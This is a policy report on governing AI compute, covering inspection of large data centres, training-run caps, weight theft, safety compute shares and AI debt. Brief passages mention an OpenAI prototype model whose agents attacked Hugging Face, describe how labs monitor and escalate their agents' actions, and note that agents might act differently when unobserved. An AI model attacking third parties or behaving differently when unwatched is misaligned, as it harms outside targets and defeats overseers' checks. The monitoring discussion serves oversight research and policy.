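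Governments can get some of the advantages of both concentrating and spreading control of AI by spreading oversight more widely than the models themselves. Several governments, independent testers and a legislature could all have the right to inspect the same few developers, and none of them would need a copy of the model weights. That would limit what a company's leaders could do in secret without giving more people the means to attack a power grid.

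At present, legal authority over compute is far more concentrated than its use. No developer used more than about 15% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, while the US government has authority over the 72% located in the United States. The data centre review suggests that American companies also operate about half of the compute outside the United States and China. If so, the US government's potential reach is about 80%, not counting its claims over chips that others operate.

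Another American developer would therefore add a competitor but provide little protection against an abusive American government. A site abroad would help more if a local company ran it, though the company would probably still need American chips to expand. For now, the main checks on the American government are Congress, the courts and companies willing to challenge an order. The June letter took effect within days, which left them little time to act.

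## Whether large sites are easier to oversee and to protect

Legal authority over a data centre is of little use if officials can't find out what happens inside it or can't stop someone from stealing what it holds. Large sites make both jobs easier in some ways and harder in others, because they are easy to find and almost impossible to move. Analysts can follow construction at a campus like Abilene from permits, company documents and satellite pictures. An inspector would know exactly where to go, but so would a spy looking for an employee to bribe or an air force choosing targets.

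### Why regulators look at chips

Compute governance means using control of chips and data centres to observe, allocate or limit AI development. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for it. Nineteen people wrote it, some of them then at OpenAI. The paper compares compute with the other things a developer needs (data, algorithms and skilled people) and gives four reasons why compute is the easiest to govern.

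Large AI sites draw so much power that outsiders can detect them, and frontier sites have become easier to detect as they have grown. An AI supercomputer newly announced in early 2024 had 20,000 H100s and drew about 25 megawatts. The computing equipment at Abilene will need more than 30 times as much power.

An owner can also withhold compute, since a chip busy with one customer's work can't do another's. Published algorithms have no similar protection. For example, the American government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s.

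Compute, unlike talent, is easy to count because chips have known speeds. A government that tried to track what every researcher knows would also violate their rights. New chips come from only a handful of companies. A single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require, and only three firms make high-bandwidth memory.

Regulating only finished AI products, as governments do with cars, would miss some risks. Sastry and colleagues argue that running one copy of a model takes little compute, so regulators couldn't find every copy once the weights leaked. A model can also do harm before anyone sells it, as OpenAI's prototype did in July.

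Some writers compare AI training to uranium enrichment, a slow and expensive step that inspectors have monitored for decades. They admit that the comparison has a weakness. An inspector who finds highly enriched uranium can guess what it is for because it has few uses, but a capable model has thousands, and a hall full of chips looks much the same whatever the model is for.

### Seeing, steering and stopping

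The most modest use of compute governance is to see who is training which models. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests. They also had to report any computing cluster faster than about 50,000 H100 chips. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Cloud companies could do some of this reporting, because they already record how many chip-hours each customer uses. They could also help in an emergency by identifying whose system is causing trouble and switching it off. With such help, Hugging Face might have learned sooner who was attacking it in July.

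Governments can also steer compute towards work they want, such as AI that repairs software, or slow the whole field by limiting how many chips factories make. A production limit would raise prices for everyone, including universities and small companies that already struggle to pay. It would also discourage investment in new factories.

Sastry and colleagues describe an alternative, a compute reserve that would work a little like a central bank. The government would buy most new AI chips at market prices and decide every six months how many to release. If AI were moving too fast for society to adapt, the government might fill only half of each order and keep the rest until the next review. Chipmakers would still earn money and have a reason to expand.

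A full reserve would be a compute overhang held by the government, though. Releasing it all at once, perhaps after an election, could cause the kind of jump in AI capabilities that a slowdown is supposed to prevent. The chips would also lose value while they sat unused, unless the government rented them out for less risky work.

The most forceful use is to stop forbidden training. Chips could have built-in limits on how many others they can connect to, to prevent anyone from combining them into a very large cluster. They could need a digital licence that a regulator renews periodically. Or a large training run might require approval from several parties, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them. Sastry and colleagues call these ideas highly speculative. An off switch for the world's AI chips would also be an attractive target for hackers, and possibly for a misaligned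 AI.

### Following a cap from the factory to the inspection

A treaty that caps the size of training runs has to do more than state a limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed example drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants the world to stop building superintelligent AI. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24.

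Enforcement would start at the factory, with officials tracking each new AI chip through testing, packaging and delivery to a site they monitor. Owners would have to declare chips already in use, and governments would check the declarations against sales records, electricity use and whistleblower reports.

Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and at a fifth of their peak speed they would take about five years to do 10^24 operations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a similar approach, which first excludes compute that can't support a large training run, such as home computers, and then checks how people use the rest.

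Inside a monitored site, the developer declares what it is running and inspectors look for signs that the declaration is false. For example, chips that serve customers constantly exchange data with the internet, while a training run mostly reads data stored nearby. Inspectors can also measure power and network use, or repeat part of a declared job to see whether they get the same result. If they still can't tell what a group of chips is doing, they can have those chips switched off or, in the worst case, close the whole site.

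The table compares this cap with three other thresholds. The times are for the finished Abilene campus, assuming it runs at a fifth of its peak speed.

| Rule | Operations in training | What happens above the threshold | Time needed at Abilene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, monitored runs | 10^22 | Approval and monitoring | 25 seconds |
| Draft treaty, prohibited runs | 10^24 | Prohibition | 41 minutes |
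| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Duty to assess and reduce serious risks | 7 hours |
| Biden's 2023 order (revoked) | 10^26 | Report to the government | 3 days |

A site this size could therefore exceed the treaty's cap within about an hour. Annual or even weekly visits would be almost useless, so inspectors would need equipment that monitors the chips continuously. Large sites are easy to find, but the larger the site, the less a visit reveals about how its chips were recently used.

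The table also shows how hard it is to choose a threshold. Biden's would have missed most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. The treaty's cap would have prohibited DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 operations and that anyone can download. The size of a training run is only a stand-in for dangerous development, which regulators would prefer to ban directly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls a direct ban intractable for now, because nobody understands the dangers well enough to define them.

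### Why a cap has to keep falling

Training a model of a given quality gets cheaper every year. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this with a simple formula:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends on training compute, f_h turns that money into operations, and f_a turns the operations into the model's performance p. Better chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a. Training a system to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. GPT-3 needed at least $4.6 million of cloud computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for about a tenth of that.

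If the trends from earlier sections continue, with the compute needed for a given performance halving every eight months and chips delivering 30% more per dollar each year, the cost of training a model to that performance will fall by a factor of roughly 3.7 a year. A model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $74 million in two years, $20 million in three and $1.5 million in five. The eight-month estimate is uncertain, so the three-year figure could be anywhere from $3 million to $77 million.

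These improvements let more people afford to train a model as good as today's best, and they let the richest developers train something better. Pilz and colleagues conclude that the largest investors will usually be the first to reach a dangerous capability, such as designing a biological weapon or evading human control, and that others will reach it later for less money.

The best argument for concentrating oversight on large sites is that it can give governments time to prepare. A government that watches a few companies closely can learn about a dangerous new capability before most criminals and hostile states have it. Software makers with early access to Anthropic's Mythos model are already using their head start to repair flaws.

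Hacking tests of the open-weight model Kimi K3 suggest that the warning period may be short. If a developer publishes a model's weights, or a thief copies them, there may be no warning period.

Whether oversight of the leaders is enough depends on the kind of danger. In hacking, defenders with a better model may keep attackers out even after the attackers' models improve. But a working design for a dangerous virus is just as deadly even if someone else has a better model. Pilz and colleagues accept that in biology the attacker may have a lasting advantage, and that governments might then have to restrict the spread of the capability itself.

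Specialised models make oversight harder because they can need far less compute. The protein model AlphaFold 2 took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than its general one. A threshold that low would cover some risky biology models, but it would also affect many ordinary laboratories.

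A cap meant to hold capability steady must therefore fall as algorithms improve, and each reduction brings in smaller sites. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) ask which part of enforcement would fail first as the cap falls. They think monitoring known sites and tracking new chips could still work under a low cap, though at a higher cost. They expect hidden sites to be hard to find, because a small site looks like many other buildings.

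The public record still has large gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI has located sites holding only about 15% of the world's AI compute, although it searched only for the largest ones. A government with access to customs records and electricity bills could do much better. But many chips entered service before anyone kept a register, so an agreement signed in 2030 would start with more untraced chips than one signed today. Koopmanschap and Barten don't cover law and politics, and a country may refuse an inspection even if it would be technically simple.

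Scaling helps regulators in one respect. As long as more compute keeps producing better models, the best models will come from very large sites, and inspectors will know where those sites are. Compute governance should therefore work much better for slowing frontier development than for permanently preventing people from obtaining an older capability.

### Surveillance and abuse

A government that monitors every large training run can also see information it doesn't need, because cloud records may reveal a company's plans or its customers' private data. A regulator that collected such records from every leading developer would be a major target for espionage, and a leak could help rivals catch up. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge these risks and also warn that careless compute governance could entrench authoritarian regimes.

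Rules on large-scale compute protect privacy mainly by leaving small users alone. In 2022, AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of high-end chips produced, and an even smaller share of all chips. No private individual trains a model with 10^26 operations. The objection about personal privacy is weak at that scale, because the rules apply to a few very large companies that already face tax inspectors and safety regulators.

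Falling training costs strengthen the objection. Sixteen H100s are well within the budget of a university department or a medium-sized company, so the draft treaty would affect thousands of organisations that have never come close to building a frontier model. It would also restrict research on AI algorithms, and governments could interview researchers to enforce this. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty creates some opportunities for authoritarian rule and could expose sensitive information. They accept these drawbacks because they expect superintelligence to kill everyone if developers build it with anything like today's methods. Someone who thinks the danger is much smaller would have good reason not to accept them.

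Abuse of power is a serious concern even if the rules affect only five companies. An official who can veto a training run could favour a friendly company or punish one that criticised the president. The June 2026 order against Anthropic showed that a government can act quickly on a model without publishing its criteria.

Some safeguards are fairly ordinary. A legislature can list the information a regulator may demand and let companies appeal to a court, and the regulator can review its thresholds every year. Suitable chips might also let a company prove that it had stayed below a cap without revealing anything else about its work. That would remove much of the reason to fear inspections, but engineers still have to show that such proofs are hard to fake.

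### Keeping thieves away from the weights

Stolen weights undermine most of the controls above. A thief avoids the expensive training run that regulators can see and needs only enough chips to run the finished model. The thief can also remove the developer's safeguards.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, sets out five security levels. A company at level one can probably stop amateurs, and one at level two can stop professional hackers looking for easy targets. Level three is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. A company at level four can resist routine operations by the most capable spy agencies, and one at level five can resist even their top-priority operations. RAND thought level five was out of reach at the time and would probably require help from national security agencies.

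Large sites make better protection affordable. Much of the cost of guards, staff vetting and separate networks doesn't depend on the number of chips. If these measures cost $100 million, they would add about 0.3% to the $31.2 billion price of the Abilene campus but a third to the price of a $300 million national data centre. RAND advised developers to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of tightly controlled systems, which is easier with a few large sites than with fifty small ones.

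A developer can train a model at one heavily secured site in Texas, but its customers are spread around the world, and serving them quickly and in large numbers usually means copying the weights to data centres in several regions, including some owned by other companies. A thief will target the least secure of these data centres. Concentration also makes a successful theft more valuable, because someone who gets into the right cluster can take the product of billions of dollars of research.

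Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (2026) reports that Anthropic has set up highly restricted clusters to train and run its most sensitive models. The company plans to move more of its research into similar environments, because a rival could use its training methods even without the model weights. It is also replacing outside software with its own, partly written by Claude, so that attackers are less likely to get in through a flaw in someone else's code.

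The company postponed training its next frontier model from November to January, partly to better protect its weights. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November and said that no security incident had prompted it. Security work can therefore slow a developer down a little, at least when the developer is willing to wait for it.

Anthropic has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. *AI thinks different*, a post on the technology blog Birchtree, quotes Amodei calling the number typical of what AI is now uncovering across the industry, and suggests that some older and larger companies have probably found far more. A total like this mixes trivial bugs with serious ones, and nobody knows how many flaws remain. But it suggests that even a company unusually worried about theft had thousands of weaknesses its staff hadn't noticed, and that attackers with similar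 models could have looked for them too.

Better security can make oversight harder. A restricted cluster works by keeping people out, and every inspector is one more person who could leak something or be tricked. Anthropic has started to work with embedded evaluators, outsiders who get access much like an employee's, so it evidently thinks the risk is manageable. Many checks, such as counting chips and measuring power use, don't require access to the weights.

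An evaluator inside the company can find things a site inspector would miss. In July, an inspector at OpenAI's data centre would have seen chips doing permitted work. The signs of trouble were in the agents' messages and in OpenAI's network records.

### Drones over data centres

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centre facilities in the Middle East. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes the strikes as a response to Operation Epic Fury, the American military campaign against Iran. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage. Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guards had targeted the site in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence work.

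The strikes show that an attacker can disable a large cluster without destroying its chips. The cluster can't run without its transformers and cooling equipment, which are often exposed. Operators can reinforce buildings, put them underground, jam drones or pay for air defences, but these measures are expensive and may fail against repeated waves of cheap drones.

A physical attack would have mixed effects on AI risk. Destroying a training cluster would slow one developer, but the model's weights would survive if there was a copy elsewhere. An attack on a site that serves customers could immediately disrupt the hospitals, banks and government offices that depend on it. Fear of attack could also weaken oversight if governments respond by building underground and telling outsiders less.

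Brookings, a think tank in Washington, identifies four dangers of building frontier sites abroad. One is physical attack, and another is theft or sabotage by spies and insiders. A host government might also use its own laws to demand data or change how a site operates. The fourth danger is that the United States could come to depend on foreign sites that it can't quickly replace, which the host could exploit in a dispute. This would resemble America's reliance on Taiwanese chip factories, though Brookings doubts that data centres will ever become that concentrated.

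The paper considers these issues from the US government's perspective. A host government's power to enter a data centre and order changes puts American secrets at risk, but safety inspectors also need that power. If the United States negotiated it away to protect its companies, neither government might properly check a frontier site in the host country.

American developers have reasons to build data centres abroad. Some US counties have stopped approving them, power connections can take years, and Gulf states offer cheap energy and investment. Brookings therefore asks which kinds of work should go where. Answering customers' questions works better from a nearby data centre, while training can happen almost anywhere with enough power. Training is therefore fairly easy to keep at home, but someone might still steal the weights of models run abroad to serve foreign customers.

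Brookings hasn't yet estimated how likely any of these dangers are. The paper sets out questions for a nine-month project, which Google's charitable arm helps fund. The March strikes show that attacks on data centres can happen, but three damaged facilities in one conflict don't give insurers or governments a rate they could apply to a site in Norway.

### What makes a site safer

Inspection rights probably make the biggest difference. Without them, outsiders can roughly estimate a site's compute from its size, but can infer almost nothing about what the site does. Useful rights would cover internal research and include access to records after an accident and continuous measurement of power and network activity, since a single visit misses so much.

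Who owns the chips at a site affects who can give inspectors accurate information. At Abilene, Oracle knows how many chips are running and OpenAI knows what they are used for, so a rule that binds only one of them would leave out part of what inspectors need. But the split also lets an inspector compare the two companies' records, and both would have to lie consistently to hide a large training run. Google owns the chips its AI lab uses, so an inspector there would have no second company's records to compare and would need independent measurements.

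The design of a site can help prevent theft and support oversight. A cluster used only for training and research needs few connections to the outside world, so it is easier to guard and unusual traffic is easier to notice. The same separation would also make hacking tests less likely to spill onto the internet. Companies won't like it, because they would lose some freedom to move chips from customers to research when demand is low.

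Spreading compute over several sites reduces the damage from any one attack, and it needn't ruin oversight. Five campuses of 200 megawatts each are still much too big to hide, and inspectors could visit all of them. Fifty small sites would be harder to oversee.

Location matters most when it determines whether anyone capable is responsible for the site. A good host country has courts that limit its officials, staff who understand AI, and some way to defend the buildings. Few countries have all of these. If the host lacks inspectors, an agreement could admit foreign or international ones before construction begins. Abu Dhabi's 5-gigawatt campus still needs American licences for its chips, so the US government could ask for continuous monitoring and separate training clusters before the chips arrive. It would have much less leverage once they are running.

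## How much of the new compute goes to safety work

Outsiders currently have only a few figures on how much of their compute AI developers use to make AI safer. These figures measure different things, and most come from the developers themselves. An inspector with access to a developer's records could find out how much that developer uses.

### What safety researchers need chips for

Testing takes more compute than it might seem because rare behaviour only shows up over many runs. If a model does something dangerous once in 47,000 decisions, a tester has to watch about 141,000 decisions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. That rate is realistic, since Anthropic's monitors blocked about one in 47,000 decisions by the company's own research and engineering agents in August 2026, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

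Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model by running it on large amounts of text, recording its internal activity and often training a second model to sort that activity into recognisable concepts. Other researchers train safer versions of a model, usually several at a time, to find out which change in the training improved safety.

Monitoring needs more compute as AI use grows. OpenAI's newest system starts with detectors that use little compute and check a model's internal activity token by token, as Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains. Anything suspicious goes to a series of increasingly capable AI agents. Anthropic checks every action by its internal agents before it happens and reviews their work afterwards. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that the later review flags roughly 100,000 transcripts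 a week, of which about 50 reach a human. More chips would let Anthropic run more automated checks but wouldn't give its staff more time to read transcripts.

AI agents can also do safety research. Some have researched how to supervise stronger models, at a cost of about $18,000. OpenAI gives this ability as one reason to build an automated AI researcher. But the same agents can do capability research, so a company can easily move them from one to the other.

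### What the companies report

The clearest recent figures come from Anthropic. Between 13 and 20 July 2026, it used about 6% of its R&D compute for safety, including alignment, interpretability and evaluation, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). Safety made up about 12% of the R&D that AI agents carried out.

Some news reports confuse the 6% and 12% figures. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* presents them as a range for "safety monitoring". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives 12% as the agents' share of all R&D compute.

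Anthropic measured these shares but hasn't promised to maintain them. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it says it expects the numbers to change if developers agree to slow down together. It considers the safety figures conservative because when work helps safety and capability equally, it counts that work as capability. But the figures exclude the compute used to serve customers. If Anthropic divides its chips evenly between customers and R&D, as OpenAI did in 2025, 6% of R&D compute is 3% of the total. The figures also cover only one week, and a single large training run could change the share a lot.

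In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to the problem of controlling AI far smarter than people, and set up a "Superalignment" team to do the work. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that OpenAI never fulfilled the pledge. According to Quartz, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and one person said the leaders had never settled whether the pledge meant 20% a year for four years or 5% a year. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 after both its leaders resigned. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent* summarises a later New Yorker investigation, which put the team's share of compute at 1% to 2%.

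OpenAI told US senators in 2024 that it had promised the compute to AI safety over several years, which could mean that safety work outside the team counts too. Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge in full, the promised compute would soon have been a small share of its total. OpenAI's compute grew an estimated 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. If the compute it had "secured" in 2023 meant chips already in use, a fifth of that would be just over 1% of the 2025 amount.

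The figure of 20% came up again in August 2026, this time for the extra compute that safety monitoring uses. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced stronger safeguards after the attack on Hugging Face and early signs that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the compute for whatever OpenAI monitors. If that work took up a quarter of OpenAI's chips, the monitoring would need another 5% of them.

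Altman said OpenAI had moved "a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring, according to remarks quoted by thezvi, but he gave no number. OpenAI had previously watched only its "highest risk workloads" closely, according to Fortune (2026). The new rules cover reinforcement learning and tests with tools for its stronger models, and every use of Astra.

| Developer | Figure | What it measures |
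|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6% | Safety's share of R&D compute in one week of July 2026 |
| Anthropic | 12% | Safety's share of the compute for R&D by AI agents in the same week |
| OpenAI | 20% | A pledge of the compute secured by July 2023, over several years |
| OpenAI | 1% to 2% | The Superalignment team's reported share of compute |
| OpenAI | About 20% | Extra compute for monitoring, relative to the work monitored, from August 2026 |

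Anyone who ranked the two companies by these numbers would be comparing a week of research, a broken promise and a surcharge.

### The same share of a bigger total

A safety team can get many more chips while its share stays the same. OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.6 gigawatts in 2024 to 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, according to Investor.bg's *Приходите на OpenAI са надхвърлили 20 млрд. долара през 2025 г*. A team with a constant 6% of that capacity would have gone from 36 to 114 megawatts. If its share had fallen to 3%, it would still have grown to 57 megawatts.

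Whether that share is enough depends on how fast safety work's need for compute grows. Suppose a developer's total compute triples every year and 6% is exactly enough for safety today. The table shows the share safety would need later.

| Yearly growth in the compute safety work needs | Share needed after one year | Share needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4% | 2% |
| 3 times | 6% | 6% |
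| 5 times | 10% | 28% |

If the need for safety compute grows fivefold a year, a developer that keeps giving safety work 6% of its compute will have less than a quarter of what it needs after three years, even though its safety team will have 27 times as many chips.

The compute needed for different kinds of safety work will probably grow at different rates. Monitoring should grow roughly in line with model use, as long as the monitors don't have to become more thorough. Testing could grow faster, because researchers have to build longer and more realistic tests when a model can recognise that it is being tested. Nobody knows whether a 6% share is enough even today.

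Some safety research needs few chips. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's caveat that some safety research relies more on human expertise. A low share of compute could therefore mean that a company neglects safety, or that its safety teams lack people or ideas rather than chips. Knowing how often a safety team asks for compute and doesn't get it would help distinguish the two. At OpenAI, the rejected requests were better evidence of a problem than the low percentage was.

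### Public compute for outside researchers

Governments could give computing power to safety researchers who don't work for an AI developer. In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation began a pilot of a National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers free access to computing. Its first call for projects was about safe, secure and trustworthy AI, a broad category that can include work on patient privacy as well as loss of control. In Britain, the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project offers outside researchers grants of up to £1 million and access to computing.

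These schemes could pay for many useful small experiments. One £1 million grant would cover more than 50 projects the size of Anthropic's $18,000 experiment, if the researchers already had a good model to work with. But public machines can't replace the safety compute inside companies. If half of Anthropic's 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 were for R&D, and 6% of that half went to safety, safety work would have had about 36,000. All of Isambard-AI would add only about 15% to that, and safety researchers have to share the machine with other users.

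Britain plans to expand its public pool of compute twentyfold by 2030. This would substantially help safety researchers if they got a fixed share, but the headline target is for total capacity. The Genesis Mission's main goal is scientific productivity rather than safety.

Outside researchers also need access to models. They can download an open-weight model and study its internals on public compute, but they can't do that with Astra or Claude unless the developer gives them access. A government that wants independent research on the most capable systems would have to negotiate that access as well as buy chips. Public compute is most valuable for questions that researchers can answer with open models, and for checking results that companies publish about their own models.

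### Would it be safer to serve more users?

Some proposals focus on the compute that developers don't use for safety work. In September 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that committing the "significant majority of compute" to serving people was one of the best ways to develop AI safely, according to Associated Press' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He said Meta had made this commitment and other companies could do the same, as *Mark Zuckerberg critica apelos para desacelerar desenvolvimento da IA* (2026) reports. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, writing in Townhall, wants every frontier developer to promise at least 75% of its compute to serving people.

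The case for this is mainly about loss of control. Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI lab, calls racing towards recursive self-improvement one of the riskiest ways to lose control of powerful models, according to Asianet Newsable's *META’s Zuckerberg, Wang Push Back On Calls To Slow AI Progress*. Compute used to answer customers' questions isn't being used to train a stronger model at the same time.

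Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives some support for limiting research compute. METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. Tadepalli replies that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments, and that accounting for this brings AI's share below half. This depends partly on what Anthropic had an incentive to do, which isn't the same as a record of what it did. The argument uses a simple model of research:

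software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Thayer cites an estimate that developers now spend less than 40% of their compute on running models for use. If a company raised that share from 40% to 75%, the share left for everything else would fall from 60% to 25%. If labour stayed the same, software progress would be about a third slower, according to the formula. The slowdown would be larger if the company also had to run fewer AI research agents.

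The effect wouldn't last long, though. If the company's total compute quadrupled every year, its R&D would have as many chips as before in less than eight months, and R&D compute would then keep growing at its earlier rate. Meta's AI infrastructure is passing five gigawatts, according to *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026). A quarter of that is about as much power as the entire Abilene campus will use.

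Serving users also has risks, since wider use makes misuse and accidents more likely. Customers' payments help buy the next set of chips, and their conversations can become training data. But developers also learn from widespread use how their current models fail, which is useful to know before they build stronger ones.

Zuckerberg adds that customers will reject AI agents that don't do what they ask, so any company that neglects alignment will fall behind. This is a good reason to expect polite, obedient products, but a weaker reason to expect safe behaviour from models that customers never see, such as the prototype that attacked Hugging Face. Customers also can't tell whether a helpful agent would behave differently if nobody were checking.

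A 75% rule could reduce safety work, since alignment research and capability research would compete for the remaining quarter. A limit that applies only to capability research avoids this problem. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic has discussed two other options: reserving some compute for safety and limiting how much compute AI research agents can use. A reserve protects the safety team but does little to slow AI development, so it would work best alongside one of the limits.

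### Who could check the split

Zuckerberg's statement of Meta's pledge includes no percentage, and "serving people" could include the systems that choose Instagram posts. A serious rule would need definitions and an auditor. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how this might work. A company would log every job on its chips, with details such as the person responsible, the hardware, the model and the data. It would convert the chip hours to a common unit, sort the jobs into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would then check them.

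Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also helps safety. They have a separate category for customer work that feeds back into training. In their made-up example of a company that slows down, capability research falls from 66% of compute to 20%, while serving customers takes 51%. That company would fail Thayer's 75% test even after cutting its riskiest work by more than two-thirds.

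A developer could cheat by running experiments on chips outside the audit. It could also mislabel capability research, perhaps without consciously lying. Auditors also couldn't read the conversations of customers whose data the company doesn't keep. Dean and Larsen therefore want false reports to carry legal liability, for example by having companies include the figures in financial disclosures.

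Thayer expects the evaluators already working inside the companies to check his 75% figure. Anthropic plans to have its evaluators monitor such figures, but OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes evaluators who assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring instead. OpenAI's evaluators would also need access to the computing logs to check Thayer's figure.

Dean and Larsen think robust audits could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies were trying hard to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, audits could catch a company that promised customers 75% and gave them 60%. But the error would be as large as the whole safety share in Anthropic's figures, so to check that share, auditors would have to look at the projects themselves. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing descriptions of about 30 non-capability projects, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they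 use.

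## Whether the money and politics make it harder to slow down

A rule that limits how developers use their chips also affects the people who paid for the chips. Lenders, chip suppliers and governments expect to gain from AI's growth, so they have reasons to resist a slowdown even if they think it would be safer. In 2026 the heads of several AI companies said they wanted to slow down, which gave an early indication of how much those reasons matter.

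### How chips turn into debt

Developers order computing capacity long before they can use it. Anthropic buys it 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Developers often don't buy the chips themselves. Tech Times' *Anthropic AI Safety Warning Meets $35B Compute Deal* (2026) describes a typical arrangement from June, involving the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone and the chip designer Broadcom. A company set up for the purpose borrows about $35 billion and buys the chips. Anthropic leases them, and its lease payments repay the lenders.

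Suppliers sometimes share the risk. In a similar $63 billion deal in October, Broadcom promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026) reports that Broadcom would pay the difference between 72.5% of what Anthropic still owes and the amount the equipment sells for. If Anthropic owed $40 billion and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion and the lenders would lose $11 billion. Broadcom and the lenders therefore have a stake in Anthropic's growth, though neither has any say in how it trains its models.

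Once the chips are operational, developers must pay for them even if they sit idle. Tech Times argues that this gives developers a strong incentive to keep using them, and that each new order makes collective restraint harder.

### How much the industry owes

Until recently, the largest technology companies could pay for most of their construction from profits. In May, members of a New York Fed advisory group (2026) noted that these companies increasingly need more money than their businesses generate.

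Estimates of AI borrowing depend on what they include. JPMorgan's Michael Cembalest put it at about $320 billion between January and early September 2026, as Tiarsmith reports in *AI Companies' Debt Now Equals 68% of New Long-Term U.S. Treasury Borrowing* (2026). That covers Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and Nvidia, including separate financing companies whose obligations they back. The Straits Times' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026) gives about $500 billion for the technology sector over nine months. According to Schroeder (2026), in *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system in latest Fed survey*, the Federal Reserve's broader measure of debt tied to advanced computing had reached $680 billion by October, about five times the total for all of 2023.

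Companies have promised more than they have borrowed. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) cites Federal Reserve figures of more than $1 trillion in leases that haven't started and more than $2 trillion in guarantees and contract commitments. These sums aren't directly comparable with debt, because many payments are years away and some guarantees may never cost anything.

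A government considering a slowdown has to consider banks and pension funds as well as AI companies. The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology firms, data centre developers and related borrowers, according to Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026). Mark Malek of the investment firm Siebert Financial warned in The Straits Times that even a moderate slowdown in construction could shock financial markets.

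The US government also has a reason to want AI companies to borrow less, because they compete with the Treasury for investors' money. The economist Ed Yardeni argues that this has raised the government's own borrowing costs. Ma (2026) reports in *Wall Street used to worry that too much U.S. debt would crowd* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has called much of the companies' borrowing "almost yield-agnostic", meaning that they hardly care what interest they pay. Higher interest rates alone are therefore unlikely to slow construction much while companies expect high returns.

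### Could Anthropic slow down and still pay?

Anthropic is a good test case because its chief executive wants slower progress but the company has large spending commitments. A draft prospectus for its stock market listing, seen by Reuters, listed at least $518 billion of planned spending over a decade with six partners. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be canceled* reports that Anthropic must pay about 80% of this even if it doesn't use the capacity. The largest fixed commitments are about $161 billion for Broadcom equipment, $111 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon. Anthropic also has an agreement with xAI worth up to $84.5 billion, but it can cancel most of that with 90 days' notice.

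A later version of the prospectus gave a total of $895.4 billion through 2045. The two totals cover different periods and deals, so the difference between them doesn't show how much Anthropic added in the meantime. MarketWatch's estimate of $807 billion differs from both because it mixes firm commitments with spending that may never happen (International Business Times UK, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, 2026).

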